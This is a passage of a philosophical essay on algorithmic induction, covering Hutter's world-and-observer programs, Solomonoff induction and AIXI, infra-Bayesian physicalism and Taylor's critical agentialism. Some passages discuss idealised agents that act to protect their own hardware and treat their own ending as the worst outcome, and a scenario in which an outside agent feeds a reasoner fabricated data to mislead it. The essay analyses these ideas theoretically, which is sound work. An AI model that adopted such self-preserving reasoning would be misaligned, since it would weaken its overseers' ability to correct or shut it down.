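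For a theory that gives only probabilities, Hutter replaces q with a probability distribution Q over universes and s with a distribution S over the observations made in each. Together they give the actual observations some probability P, and the quantity to minimise becomes

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P|.

The last term is the improbability in bits, which counted against the fair coin in the alternating-bits example. Hutter's own example is a stream that looks like coin tosses but consists of the binary digits of pi. Here too the coin has the shorter program, but the pi program has the lower total once the stream is long enough.

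Physicists generally take quantum theory to be irreducibly random, so every modern candidate for a theory of everything needs a huge number of extra bits to specify the random outcomes. Schmidhuber has argued that a short program generates this apparent randomness. If he is right and someone finds that program, the total description would become much shorter.

A theory needs to specify each constant of nature only as precisely as the data can support. For well-behaved models, this takes about half of log2 n bits per constant, where n is the number of observations, plus a fixed amount. With a million observations, that is about 10 bits per constant plus the fixed amount.

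Noise raises the question of whether laws compress real data at all. *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (McAllister 2005) replies to critics of McAllister's earlier claim that empirical data sets are algorithmically random and hence incompressible. The critics seem to be right. Suppose an instrument records each reading to 20 binary digits and a law correctly fixes the first 12. Even if the other 8 are pure noise, the law saves 12 bits per reading, and the total saving soon exceeds the number of bits needed to state the law.

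Hutter also uses the extended rule to argue against settling for separate theories for separate subjects. If two theories agree wherever they overlap, combining them usually gives a shorter description than keeping them apart, because they share things like arithmetic. If they disagree, as the particle and wave theories of the atomic world did, forecasts require a single theory that covers both domains. Adding a third theory just for the overlap would increase the total length, while a real unification would reduce it.

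### Why a short pair should predict well

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction does not depend on a preference for short programs, so Hutter needs another reason to trust the shortest pair. He offers one based on what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption. Suppose the multiverse of all computable universes exists and we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some great length. Most of these programs are long, but many consist of a short program followed by padding that is never read, as in the coin-tossing argument for Occam's razor. Once we discard every universe that conflicts with the observations, we are therefore most likely to be in one equivalent to the simplest that remains.

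This differs from the better-known anthropic assumption that one should reason as if one were a random human observer. Hutter samples places of every kind, living or dead, and uses the observations to narrow them down. He therefore does not have to define what counts as an observer, which is an advantage because nobody has a good definition.

However, Hutter proves only a special case, in which observers see their entire universe and s just copies u. His argument supports short world programs, but he doesn't extend it to short observer programs. The extension isn't obvious, because choosing a place at random is different from choosing at random a program that specifies a place. With 1,024 sensors, a random choice of place gives each sensor the same chance, while a random choice of program favours any sensor with a short address. Hutter's closing list of assumptions includes a random choice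 of program, since it has the observer's algorithm chosen at random.

Choosing a single pair can also go wrong. If sensors 613 and 614 have had identical readings so far, their pairs are equally long, and a rule that selects one of them gives a confident forecast where the full mixture gives even odds. Hutter acknowledges the more general problem that other programs may together have nearly as much weight as the shortest one and make quite different predictions. He follows Epicurus by keeping every consistent theory, and weights each by its length. The pairs (q, s) then become hypotheses within Solomonoff induction instead of the basis for a competing rule.

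### Is a program that predicts an explanation?

Hutter uses "explain", "describe", "predict" and "compress" almost interchangeably. He thinks that when scientists say a model explains something, they usually mean it describes the observations more compactly than the raw data do.

The link between compression and prediction is solid. *A theory of incremental compression* (2019) gives the example of a short loop that prints a million zeros. The loop could go on printing zeros, and those further zeros are a prediction. Linking compression to understanding is a bolder claim, which Gregory Chaitin summed up in the slogan "compression is comprehension". Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, takes up the slogan and describes science as running a model to learn a system's future state before the system reaches it. Hutter's program for known physics would be far too slow for this. He calls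 it a very inefficient simulation, but his rule depends only on its length.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that predicting and explaining are the same. In *Opening Paragraphs*, an extract from his book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch (1996) imagines memorising a formula that gives every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula also covers infinitely many positions that nobody has recorded, yet he thinks it expresses no more understanding of the planets than the archives do. He thinks general relativity does express more understanding, because it explains gravity through the curvature of space and time.

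Deutsch then imagines an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not design a better one or tell us how to prevent the explosion. For that, we would still have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would therefore replace experiments, but we would need theories as much as before. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out without explaining it.

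Solomonoff's universal prior would be close to this oracle if anyone could calculate it, because it supplies only a probability for the next symbol. On Deutsch's view, a program that prints the right symbols is also a predictor, however it works internally.

The best reply is that an oracle gives only forecasts, while the pair (q, s) contains the laws of a universe, which someone could in principle read. Hutter's rule also handles some of Deutsch's cases well. The planetary formula does as well as general relativity only while the data are planetary positions. When the data are a whole life's observations, including falling cups and comets, most of them have to be listed as corrections to the formula. Deutsch also mentions the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, which he says we reject without a test because it explains nothing. Hutter's rule would give it a low weight too,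 because a world program that already fixes what grass does to the body would need extra bits to make an exception for colds, and the exception would not help encode any past observation.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, make this reply more precise. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the observations by rewriting the catalogue in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the heavens. They conclude that compression is a by-product of having a model of how the parts of some subject fit together, rather than understanding itself. One should always ask which subject that is, since Kepler's model was of the planets and the stenographer's was of the notation.

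They measure a description by the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model, which is essentially Hutter's sum for theories with errors. By that measure, the shorthand eventually gives a longer description than Kepler's laws, because every new night of observations adds another full entry, while the laws leave only small errors to record. The shortest pair would probably use both kinds of pattern, with the laws of motion in q and the conventions of the notation in s. If so, the division into world and observer does some of the sorting that Queloz and Beckmann ask for.

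A short description can still be hard to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original, and it counts a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a zip program does find real patterns, though shallow ones such as repeated strings. They give a better example of unhelpful brevity from logic, where a single connective meaning "not both", written ↑, can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest. With only that symbol, "A or B" has to be written as (A↑A)↑(B↑B). They think people want theories they can remember, use, demonstrate and teach, and that these demands push human understanding towards a few clear principles.

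The shortest program for someone's observations, by contrast, might be an unlabelled tangle of instructions in which nobody could recognise a law. People have to interpret even a readable equation. F = ma and P = IV have the same form, so people have to know what the letters stand for to tell force from electrical power. So Deutsch is right that printing the correct symbols is not the same as explaining them, and Hutter claims too much when he equates the four verbs. But his selection rule doesn't depend on that claim, because one can use the rule to choose between candidate explanations without holding that every short program is an explanation.

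Theories that make all the same predictions remain a point of disagreement. Deutsch quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that it makes no difference whether we ascribe the images on astronomers' plates to gravitational fields or to curved space and time. Deutsch replies that it does, because science aims to find out what is really there. Hutter's view has something in common with Deutsch's, since he assumes an objective world and wants his rule to decide between theories that nobody can yet tell apart by experiment. He tentatively suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality.

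That last suggestion is weak, because the total length hardly constrains where the world program q ends and the observer program s begins. One could move nearly everything into s, as in the multiverse of all computable universes. One could also merge q and s into a single world program whose "universe" contains only this observer's stream, with a new s that copies it out. Each repackaging changes the total by only a constant that depends on the universal machine, so the evidence for an objective world would rest on a difference of a few bits.

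### One string of bits and a camera

Hutter calls his theory of knowledge "spartan". It treats an observer's entire experience as a single string of bits that grows with time, and every other concept, from tables to electrons, as something the observer constructs to account for that string. He says that his account of observation presupposes only that people can agree whether two finite strings of bits are the same. His complete argument assumes more. The assumptions he lists at the end include an objective world that does not depend on any particular observer, a program that computes that world, and an observer who is a computable process within it.

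The video camera that stands in for a human observer records the pointer or screen of an instrument that responds to an electron, not the electron itself. The chain of events from the electron to the pointer is part of u, and s only has to extract the camera's picture. This neatly solves an old problem in the philosophy of science, which is how terms like "electron" relate to what people observe. If the data are a person's nerve signals instead, forgetting becomes a problem. Hutter would either record the signals from birth and make them available on request, or allow for uncertain memories.

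Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, accepts the two-part theory but rejects this choice of data. Damage to someone's visual cortex changes their experience even when the signals from their eyes stay the same. He therefore replaces the sensory stream with a sequence of whole-brain states. He also stresses that s may carry out any calculation that turns a detailed physical description into a description of a brain state, and need not simply extract a part of u that is already there.

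Leuenberger argues that the brain state of a person who really lived has a far shorter description than a randomly assembled one. The shorter description consists of the laws that generate the universe and a program that finds and extracts that brain. A randomly assembled state would take a number of bits comparable to the brain's memory capacity, which an estimate he cites puts at least in the petabyte range. His argument assumes deterministic physics. With real quantum randomness, the shorter description would also have to specify every chance event that made a difference to the brain.

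Nerve signals and brain states give different streams of observations, and Hutter's rule cannot be used to choose between them. The rule compares pairs of world and observer descriptions that reproduce the same observations, so someone must first settle what the observations are.

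## The view that induction should start from the physical world

Rob Bensinger, a writer on the foundations of artificial intelligence, thinks induction should start from the physical world rather than from a stream of observations. A reasoner's sensors, memory and calculations are part of the physical world it is trying to understand, and he wants a theory of induction that treats them that way. He calls this project naturalized induction and presents it as an open problem. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later proposed a solution in which hypotheses describe the physical world without giving any observer a special place in it.

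### Two machines joined by tapes

Bensinger pictures Solomonoff's set-up as two computers, Alice and Everett. Alice is the reasoner and Everett is everything else. Everett's output appears on Alice's input tape, and if Alice can act, her output appears on his. They have no other contact. Bensinger calls this arrangement Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body affect each other but that each could exist without the other.

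Alice can learn how Everett works in any amount of detail and still have no hypothesis in which he damages her, because he can only print a 0 or a 1. Real environments affect reasoners in other ways. A volcano can destroy a robot without sending unhelpful symbols to its camera, and a pill could erase someone's memories without their seeing anything unusual.

Most of Bensinger's examples are about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff induction. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, updates on them as Solomonoff induction does, and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward. Bensinger imagines an AIXI robot dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Its hypotheses are programs that go on printing symbols, so it expects to keep receiving observations after the anvil lands. Adding programs that halt would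 not help much, he argues, because a halt instruction takes extra bits and no past observation can be evidence for it, since a reasoner whose data had ended would not be there to notice.

He is right that nobody can learn from experience that their own data will end. But the method can account for this possibility better than he allows. Some programs in the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to slightly less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, attribute such gaps to the possibility that an interaction ends at some finite time. One could therefore read the missing probability as the chance that the data end, although Solomonoff's rescaling removes it.

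Bensinger also claims that a program whose output goes blank is always longer than one whose output turns to garbage. That seems wrong for programs that simulate a world. Suppose an anvil is about to fall on sensor 613, and the readout part of the program prints 1 for a high voltage and 0 otherwise. The world program already simulates the anvil, so the whole program prints zeros after the impact without any extra bits. Another readout might stop printing when the wire breaks. Both readouts print the same data before the impact, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths.

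### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger wants to keep the distinction between a reasoner's data and the world. A reasoner that puts everything in one category makes mistakes, which he illustrates with TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. The program represented falling as being carried by a character called gravity, so when Henry Ant slipped into a river, gravity had to be in the river too. Since gravity could not swim and had no friends to rescue it, the program concluded that gravity drowned.

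He proposes instead that the reasoner keep data and world separate and connect them with explicit bridge hypotheses, which it can revise. He imagines a reasoner called Cai that sees a sequence of colours and lives in a grid of tiles governed by fixed rules. Cai is itself a pattern of tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. One bridge hypothesis might link the colours Cai sees to the state of its left-hand tile. Cai could then work out that smashing this tile would end its experiences, or that rebuilding it might replace the colours with smells.

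This is close to Hutter's observer program. Programs that contain such links are already in Solomonoff's mixture, so it is misleading to say that the method has only one fixed bridge. But an observer program covers only the reasoner's input, while Bensinger's bridges also link physical states to the reasoner's beliefs, memories and goals. If Cai knows which tiles store its goals, it can predict how changing those tiles would affect its later behaviour. Bensinger also wants the prior to favour simple physical worlds and simple bridges, instead of any short program that prints the data, but he doesn't give a formula for such a prior.

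### The specialists' reply

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument, and he posted one of their replies. The specialist sets aside the fact that nobody can run AIXI and argues that, as an ideal, it has fewer of these defects than Bensinger thinks.

The specialist sees no real difference between death, when observations stop, and receiving the observation "nothing" and a fixed reward forever. AIXI can consider an environment that produces this outcome, and it will try to avoid the outcome if the reward is low enough. It may not know in advance that anvils are dangerous, but neither does any other learner without relevant experience. The specialist adds that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, and that people probably can't either.

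Damage can be treated similarly. Suppose that after step 718 a fault makes the command for the left arm move the right arm. From AIXI's point of view, it still gave the left-arm command, and the environment now responds differently. A computable environment that changes at step 718 is still computable, so it was among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. The same is true of a computable change to the sensors. If the change is uncomputable, no computable reasoner could work it out either.

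This answers part of the objection. AIXI can represent even serious damage to the chip as an environment in which its commands no longer have any effect, and if it expects this, it has a reason to protect the chip. AIXI would be wrong about what had happened to it, but would often take the right precautions.

The reply works less well for finite reasoners, which are the ones Bensinger ultimately cares about. The specialist treats AIXI as a policy chosen at the first step and followed from then on, and says that a chip able to compute AIXI would need no upgrades. A finite reasoner, though, might gain a lot from more memory or a better way of calculating. To recognize this, it needs hypotheses about how its future conclusions depend on its hardware, which a list of the effects of its commands doesn't supply. Bensinger's objection is therefore stronger against using Solomonoff induction as a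 model for physical reasoners than against its forecasts.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI also has a more technical difficulty with self-knowledge. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a computation can approach from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's hypotheses. The usual learning guarantees don't apply in that case, because they assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

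Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way of treating the agent as part of its world. They join its actions and observations into one stream and use the universal prior to predict both, so the agent treats its own actions as products of the same rules as everything else. They call this agent joint AIXI. People had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

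Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which every observation copies the action just taken. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, the full stream is 00 11 11. A person would soon learn to predict every second symbol, but by adapting an earlier theorem, Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's predictions of these symbols fail to converge to the right answer for some sequences of actions. The probability it gives to the whole series of copied observations falls towards zero. In ordinary AIXI, which treats actions as given from outside, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and trying to predict them disrupts joint AIXI's prediction of the easy symbols in between.

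Solomonoff's rescaling partly solves the problem. With it, the forecasts converge on the right answers in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes, provided the data never end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Both results cover the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the sequences that cause problems, so nobody yet knows how well it would behave.

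Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed in 2015. It gives the programs in the hypothesis class access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. An agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. A known procedure approximates the oracle better the longer it runs. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

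This work largely answers the complaint that a universal reasoner must be missing from its own hypotheses. But the reflective agent still receives its observations through a channel, so a hypothesis about physics still needs an observer program to produce those observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 by treating the agent as bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this approach seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

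### What is wrong with a long bridge

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a different reason to be dissatisfied with the observer program, which it calls a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that physicists state their laws in terms of things like quantum fields. The laws do not directly mention what her eyes will see when she turns her head two degrees to the right, and she calls the translation from one to the other "something monstrous". Hutter's 111 bits cover only an address, so they do not show how long the whole rule is, and Kosoy and Appel give no figure.

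If most of a hypothesis's bits describe a camera, the prior mainly favours short descriptions of cameras. The preference for short programs then loses much of its appeal, since people who favour simple theories usually expect the world to follow simple laws.

One could reply that Solomonoff induction learns the bridge quickly anyway, since by the convergence theorem an extra 1,000 bits raise the limit on the total squared error by only about 350, over an endless stream. Kosoy and Appel answer that extra bits can slow practical learning methods much more. For Thompson sampling, a well-known method of choosing between uncertain options, the time needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of the number of bits of uncertainty, so doubling the bits quadruples the time. In a game where the agent has to find a password, each extra binary digit doubles the number of possibilities to try.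 These examples are a fair warning to people who build learning systems, but they don't weaken the theorem about the ideal method.

A stronger argument uses the example of a robot whose camera is covered with a towel, so that every pixel goes black. Most physicists would immediately reject the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. But for a Cartesian reasoner, the program for this hypothesis is only slightly longer than the one for ordinary physics, because that program already contains a routine that reads the camera, and "all black" is a very simple reading.

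If the exception takes 20 bits, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing observed before the towel lands can reduce that share. That weight is far too high, because a purely physical description would first have to specify the camera in terms of particles or fields, which might take thousands of bits.

Kosoy and Appel also worry about deception. An agent in another possible universe could simulate the reasoner's surroundings and store the results where a very short observer program can find them. If the hypothesis made up of that universe and the observer program is 500 bits shorter than the true one, the reasoner gives it 2^500 times as much weight. The agent can then mislead the reasoner by altering the data at a time it chooses. The scenario is exotic, but it shows that the length of the bridge can determine which hypothesis the reasoner favors.

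Another of their complaints seems overstated. They argue that a Cartesian reasoner takes its own existence for granted, and so cannot treat evolution's explanation of how we came to exist as evidence for evolution. But Hutter's world programs run from the big bang, and a universe where nobody builds sensor 613 contains no log from it to read. A theory that accounts for the sensor's existence therefore already has an advantage.

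### Physical states and the outputs of programs

Kosoy and Appel replace the pair of world program and observer program with a joint belief about physics and computation. Their hypotheses use four ingredients:

- R is a finite set of programs, and Σ is a finite set of outputs they might give.
- Γ is the set of all functions from R to Σ. Each member assigns an output to every program, and Kosoy and Appel call it a computational universe.
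- Φ is a finite set of physical states, which can differ from one hypothesis to the next.
- Θ is a joint belief about which member of Γ is correct and which state in Φ is actual.

For instance, with three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has eight members. Only one gives the correct outputs, but a reasoner that has not run the programs doesn't know which.

Θ is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This comes from infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory in which an agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. Using a set lets a hypothesis make no claim about some part of the world. Kosoy's example in the interview is a stream whose even-numbered bits follow a rule while the odd-numbered ones follow a pattern that the reasoner has not considered. A reasoner with an ordinary prior has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and its mistakes there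 can prevent it from learning the even ones. Wyeth and Hutter's copying environment poses the same problem.

The next step, the bridge transform, uses Θ to determine which programs the physical world is running. It adds a third item to each case, a set α containing the correct computational universe and any others that the physical state leaves open. If P outputs 1 in every member of α, the physical state has fixed P's output, so P counts as running. P does not count as running if α contains two universes that differ only in P's output.

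A candidate assignment of probabilities to these cases has to pass a test. If we replace the computational universe in each case with another, and discard the cases where the replacement lies outside α, what remains must be compatible with Θ, whatever rule we used to choose the replacements. In other words, changing outputs that physics has not recorded should never produce a conflict with the hypothesis.

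### One program and a lamp

The smallest interesting case has a single program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a physical world consisting of a lamp that is on or off. The hypothesis leaves P's output completely open, but gives the probability that the lamp is on or off given each output.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If P outputs 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If P outputs 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.2 |

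Any probability we assign to "P is not running" must stay the same if P's output changes from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. So for each state of the lamp, it cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers in that column. The bottom row adds up to 0.4, so the probability that P is not running is at most 0.4, and the probability that it is running is at least 0.6.

This matches a simple mechanism in which the lamp displays P's output six times in ten and a coin toss sets it otherwise. If P outputs 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as in the table. Kosoy and Appel prove the general version, in which the limit on "not running" is the overlap between the two distributions.

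If the lamp always displays the output, the overlap is 0 and P is certainly running. If what the lamp displays doesn't depend on P, the overlap is 1 and P may not be running. But the transform never rules out that P is running, because a more detailed description of the lamp might reveal a flicker that depends on P.

The example also shows why Θ has to leave the output open. If the hypothesis included the fact that P outputs 1, changing the output to 0 would contradict the hypothesis, and P would count as running no matter what the lamp did. In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

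That makes it doubtful whether "running" is objective, since it depends on what a hypothesis takes as known. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe now physically records the fact. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't cover facts built into a hypothesis before anyone has learned them, and Kosoy and Appel leave a formal treatment for later.

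### Finding the agent in the world

To find itself, the agent includes its own program, G, among those in R. G takes a history of observations as input and outputs an action. The agent then looks for the histories on which the world runs G. Suppose a computer attached to sensor 613 runs G, and no other computer does. The world then runs G on the log of sensor 613 but not on the log of sensor 20, so the agent expects to see the log of sensor 613, even though nobody put that number into the hypothesis.

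A world that never runs G has little influence on what the agent decides, because nothing there depends on the agent's choice. The same is usually true of a world that runs G on every possible history, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel prove that, under certain conditions, their theory evaluates policies the same way as the ordinary theory when a hypothesis describes a sharp boundary between agent and environment.

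Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rule and incur no penalty for one, but it is too early to accept this. A hypothesis still has to include how physical states depend on the outputs of programs, as the lamp's table does. That takes four numbers for a lamp, but could take a long description for a robot or a brain, and ordinary physics does not obviously supply it. They had also not yet proved that their agents learn faster, or defined a counterpart of Solomonoff's prior for their hypotheses, which is needed to count the bits that the theory saves.

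### Why more computation is never worse

The theory also restricts what an agent can value. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about its own experiences and can have just two, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world may run the agent's program on the red room, on the green room, on both or on neither. Write L for the loss in each case, with higher numbers being worse. The theory requires

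L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both), and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

Running more of the agent's computations can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

It follows because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, and because the agent judges by the worst case. Suppose an agent would rather not exist than be in the red room, so we set L(neither) to 1 and L(red) to 5. Any hypothesis that allows "neither" also allows "red", so the agent's worst-case loss is always at least 5. It behaves exactly as if L(neither) were 5 or more, and its preference for not existing has no effect on its choices.

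For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of the agent never makes things worse, however miserable the copy is. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering never counts as a loss. Many people would disagree, and some would prefer death to certain kinds of life. Such preferences seem coherent even to Kosoy and Appel, and a theory of what exists and what to expect should not rule them out.

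Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, or death may never be certain enough for anyone to rank it last, because some small chance of an afterlife always remains. Changing the transform to rule out some computations would stop it from fitting together properly with more detailed descriptions of the same world. One could also accept the principle despite its strangeness. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still regarded this as the strongest objection to the theory and found that every solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions intended to remove the restriction, so it may be a fault of the first version and not of the whole approach.

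### Knowing one's own source code

A physicalist hypothesis contains no "here" and no sensor number, but the agent still has to know that G is its own program, because it finds its place by searching for G. This knowledge is technically possible, since a program can obtain its own text by a standard trick called quining. But it is the kind of knowledge that Perry's shopper lacked. Someone could have a complete printout of G, and a list of every place in the world where it runs, without realising that the printout describes them.

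A machine's designer can settle this by building the agent to search for its own code and treat the inputs it finds there as its own. The indexical remains, but it is now part of how the agent works, so no hypothesis needs to express it. This improves on searching through 1,024 sensor numbers because the same instruction works for every copy of the agent, wherever it is.

Kosoy and Appel note that a selfish physicalist agent can be restated as a Cartesian one with an unusual prior, but specifying that prior requires the agent's source code. Highly intelligent agents need long programs, at least by their measure, so an intelligent Cartesian agent gives physicalism very little prior weight and would need a great deal of data to learn it. A physicalist agent likewise gives Cartesian hypotheses little prior weight, because translating them into Kosoy and Appel's theory also requires the source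 code. This suggests that the choice between the two views depends on what information we give the reasoner without counting it toward the length of a hypothesis.

The question returns in another form when an agent has copies. Suppose computers at sensors 613 and 614, the two with the same past, both run G. When their readings diverge, the world runs G on both continued histories. Solomonoff induction gave each reading a probability of one half. Kosoy and Appel's theory includes both continuations but gives no probability that the agent will find itself in one of them. Their loss function for selfish agents counts only the copy that does best. They suggest that a reasoner who still wants to predict which copy it will be may need to add a "theory of epiphenomena". Such a theory would do much the same job as an observer program.

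People are worse off than designed agents because they don't know their own source code. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the code as a subject for future work. A person who knew only roughly what program they were would find many candidates running in the world, and could narrow them down only by comparing each one's inputs with their own observations.

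## The view that the observing agent comes before physics

People can compare a computer's inputs with their own observations without knowing their own source code. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, uses this comparison to explain what it means for an observer to be part of the physical world. While Bensinger, Kosoy and Appel start from the world and look for the reasoner in it, Taylor starts with an agent that has observations and can act, and explains physical laws in terms of what that agent could do to test them.

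She calls this position critical agentialism. "Agential" means that the account takes an agent's point of view. She prefers it to "subjective" because a subject might have observations without being able to act. "Critical" means that the agent's beliefs about the world are conjectures open to refutation, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper. She claims that physicalists face several puzzles, and that her approach answers them better than rival approaches do. She doesn't claim that physicalism is false or that everything is mental.

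### Why believe in physics?

People usually say that we should believe in physics because it predicts experimental results. A result is a reason to believe something only for someone who can find out about it, so this argument assumes that there are observers. An account of the world that leaves out observers therefore removes the reason for accepting it. In Taylor's words, such an account fails to "self-ratify".

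A physicalist can reply that observers exist and are physical, and that an observation is a certain kind of brain event. Taylor then asks why that event should count as evidence when most physical events, such as those in the liver, do not. If the physicalist answers that physics shows where the brain processes observations, Taylor objects that this is circular, because observations were supposed to be the reason for believing the physics.

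The circle seems less serious than she suggests. People used thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, and later used that theory to help decide which thermometers to trust. Similarly, we can rely on observations before we can define them physically, use them to support physics, and then use physics to find out what observations are.

Taylor could accept most of this, since it puts observation first. Her own example is water. Before modern chemistry, people knew water as the liquid they drank and found in rivers, and they could not have known its formula. Chemists could test a proposed formula only because they could already pick out water without one. Even if water was H2O all along, as a physicalist may say, investigators still had to talk about both the familiar liquid and the formula, and judge whether they matched. Taylor thinks we are now at that stage with mental things such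 as imagination. This is a good argument about the order of inquiry, though critics point out that what comes first in inquiry need not be fundamental in reality.

The argument about evidence also appears in the discussion under *Solipsism is Underrated*, an essay comparing materialism with the view that only one's own mind exists. One participant suggested that materialists could explain our sense of having irreducible experiences as a delusion, much as atheists have to explain why so many cultures developed religions. A commenter objects that Solomonoff induction, one of the best formal versions of Occam's razor, "believes in 'my observations'". If we doubt that we have observations, the commenter argues, we need some other reason to believe in physics.

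This view correctly describes how the method works, since a program keeps its weight only if it prints the observation stream. But the stream is a string of symbols, which could come from a sensor's log as well as from a person's experience. Solomonoff induction needs data that some reasoner is trying to predict, and it does not require anyone to feel anything.

### What an agent could do to refute a law

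Taylor builds up to physical laws from simple predictions of the form "if I take action A, I will then observe O". If such a prediction is false, the agent can show this by taking action A. The prediction has a precise meaning for that agent because the agent can refute it this way. An agent can also test several predictions together, because refuting any one refutes the combination.

A law covers many cases. Suppose a computer terminal accepts any whole number x and displays f(x), which is either true or false. The agent's hypothesis is that f(x) is true for every x. If the hypothesis is false, the agent could disprove it by typing some number. No amount of typing could prove it true, which is normal for a scientific law.

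The test depends on what Taylor calls a bridge condition, which is that the terminal is connected to f. If it were connected to another function, g, a result of "false" would reveal nothing about f. The bridge condition also specifies which function the agent is talking about, namely the one whose values appear on this terminal. It therefore does part of what an observer program does, but from the agent's perspective. The agent can type at the terminal without having to describe it to a machine outside the universe, as an observer program must.

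Taylor treats causes in the same way. An agent can refute "if the match is struck, it will light immediately" by striking the match and seeing no flame, but only if the agent is able to strike it. She compares this with the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defines causes by what would happen if someone intervened from outside the system under study.

In her physics example, the agent drops an object from a height it chooses in whole millimetres, and a camera records the object's height every millisecond. Under constant gravity, an object dropped from 1,000 millimetres should be at about 951 millimetres after a tenth of a second and 804 after two tenths. The agent can compare the recorded heights with these figures and try other starting heights. This tests the limited law that gravity is constant for objects dropped in this apparatus, to the camera's precision. If gravity varied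 only in places the apparatus never reaches, nothing this agent could do would reveal it. Taylor therefore counts the limited law as falsifiable for this agent, but not the claim that gravity is constant everywhere.

It seems odd for the meaning of a causal claim to depend on someone's abilities. A person whose hands are paralysed and a person holding a box of matches surely mean the same thing when they say that striking a match would light it. Taylor can soften this result because she allows agents to believe things they cannot test, and uses falsification only to make precise what can be made precise. But then the meaning the two people share has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from what people in general can do.

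### "I effectively run on C"

The same approach applies to the agent itself. Let C be a computer whose input comes from a sensor and whose output controls a motor. C keeps a history of its inputs, outputs and internal states, which the agent can consult later. Taylor considers the hypothesis "I effectively run on C". It is false if there is some policy I could adopt, and some time t, such that at least one of these would happen:

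- at time t I would observe one thing while C received a different input;
- at time t I would take one action while C produced a different output.

She says "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than this. The test still excludes a lot, because C has to match the agent under every policy the agent could adopt.

Perry's mirror example shows why the policies matter. Perry saw a man pushing a cart and did not recognise his own reflection. He was pushing a cart too, but so could another shopper have been. He could have tested whether he was looking at himself by choosing to raise an arm or stand still. A mismatch would have shown that the man was someone else. If Perry chose at random between two movements each time, a stranger moving independently would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching him ten times in a row.

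Suppose each sensor in the toy universe feeds its own computer. If a reasoner observes a 1 at some step and finds that the computer at sensor 20 received a 0 at that step, the reasoner has refuted "I effectively run on the computer at sensor 20". "This sensor" can then mean the sensor that feeds a computer I effectively run on. This meaning is testable and doesn't use the number 613 or any coordinates. The reasoner needs some way to access the computer's history, but a local connection is enough, as it was for the address 127.0.0.1.

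The definition doesn't shorten the observer program. The universal machine cannot raise an arm inside the universe it simulates to see which body moves, so the program still needs the number 613 or something equivalent.

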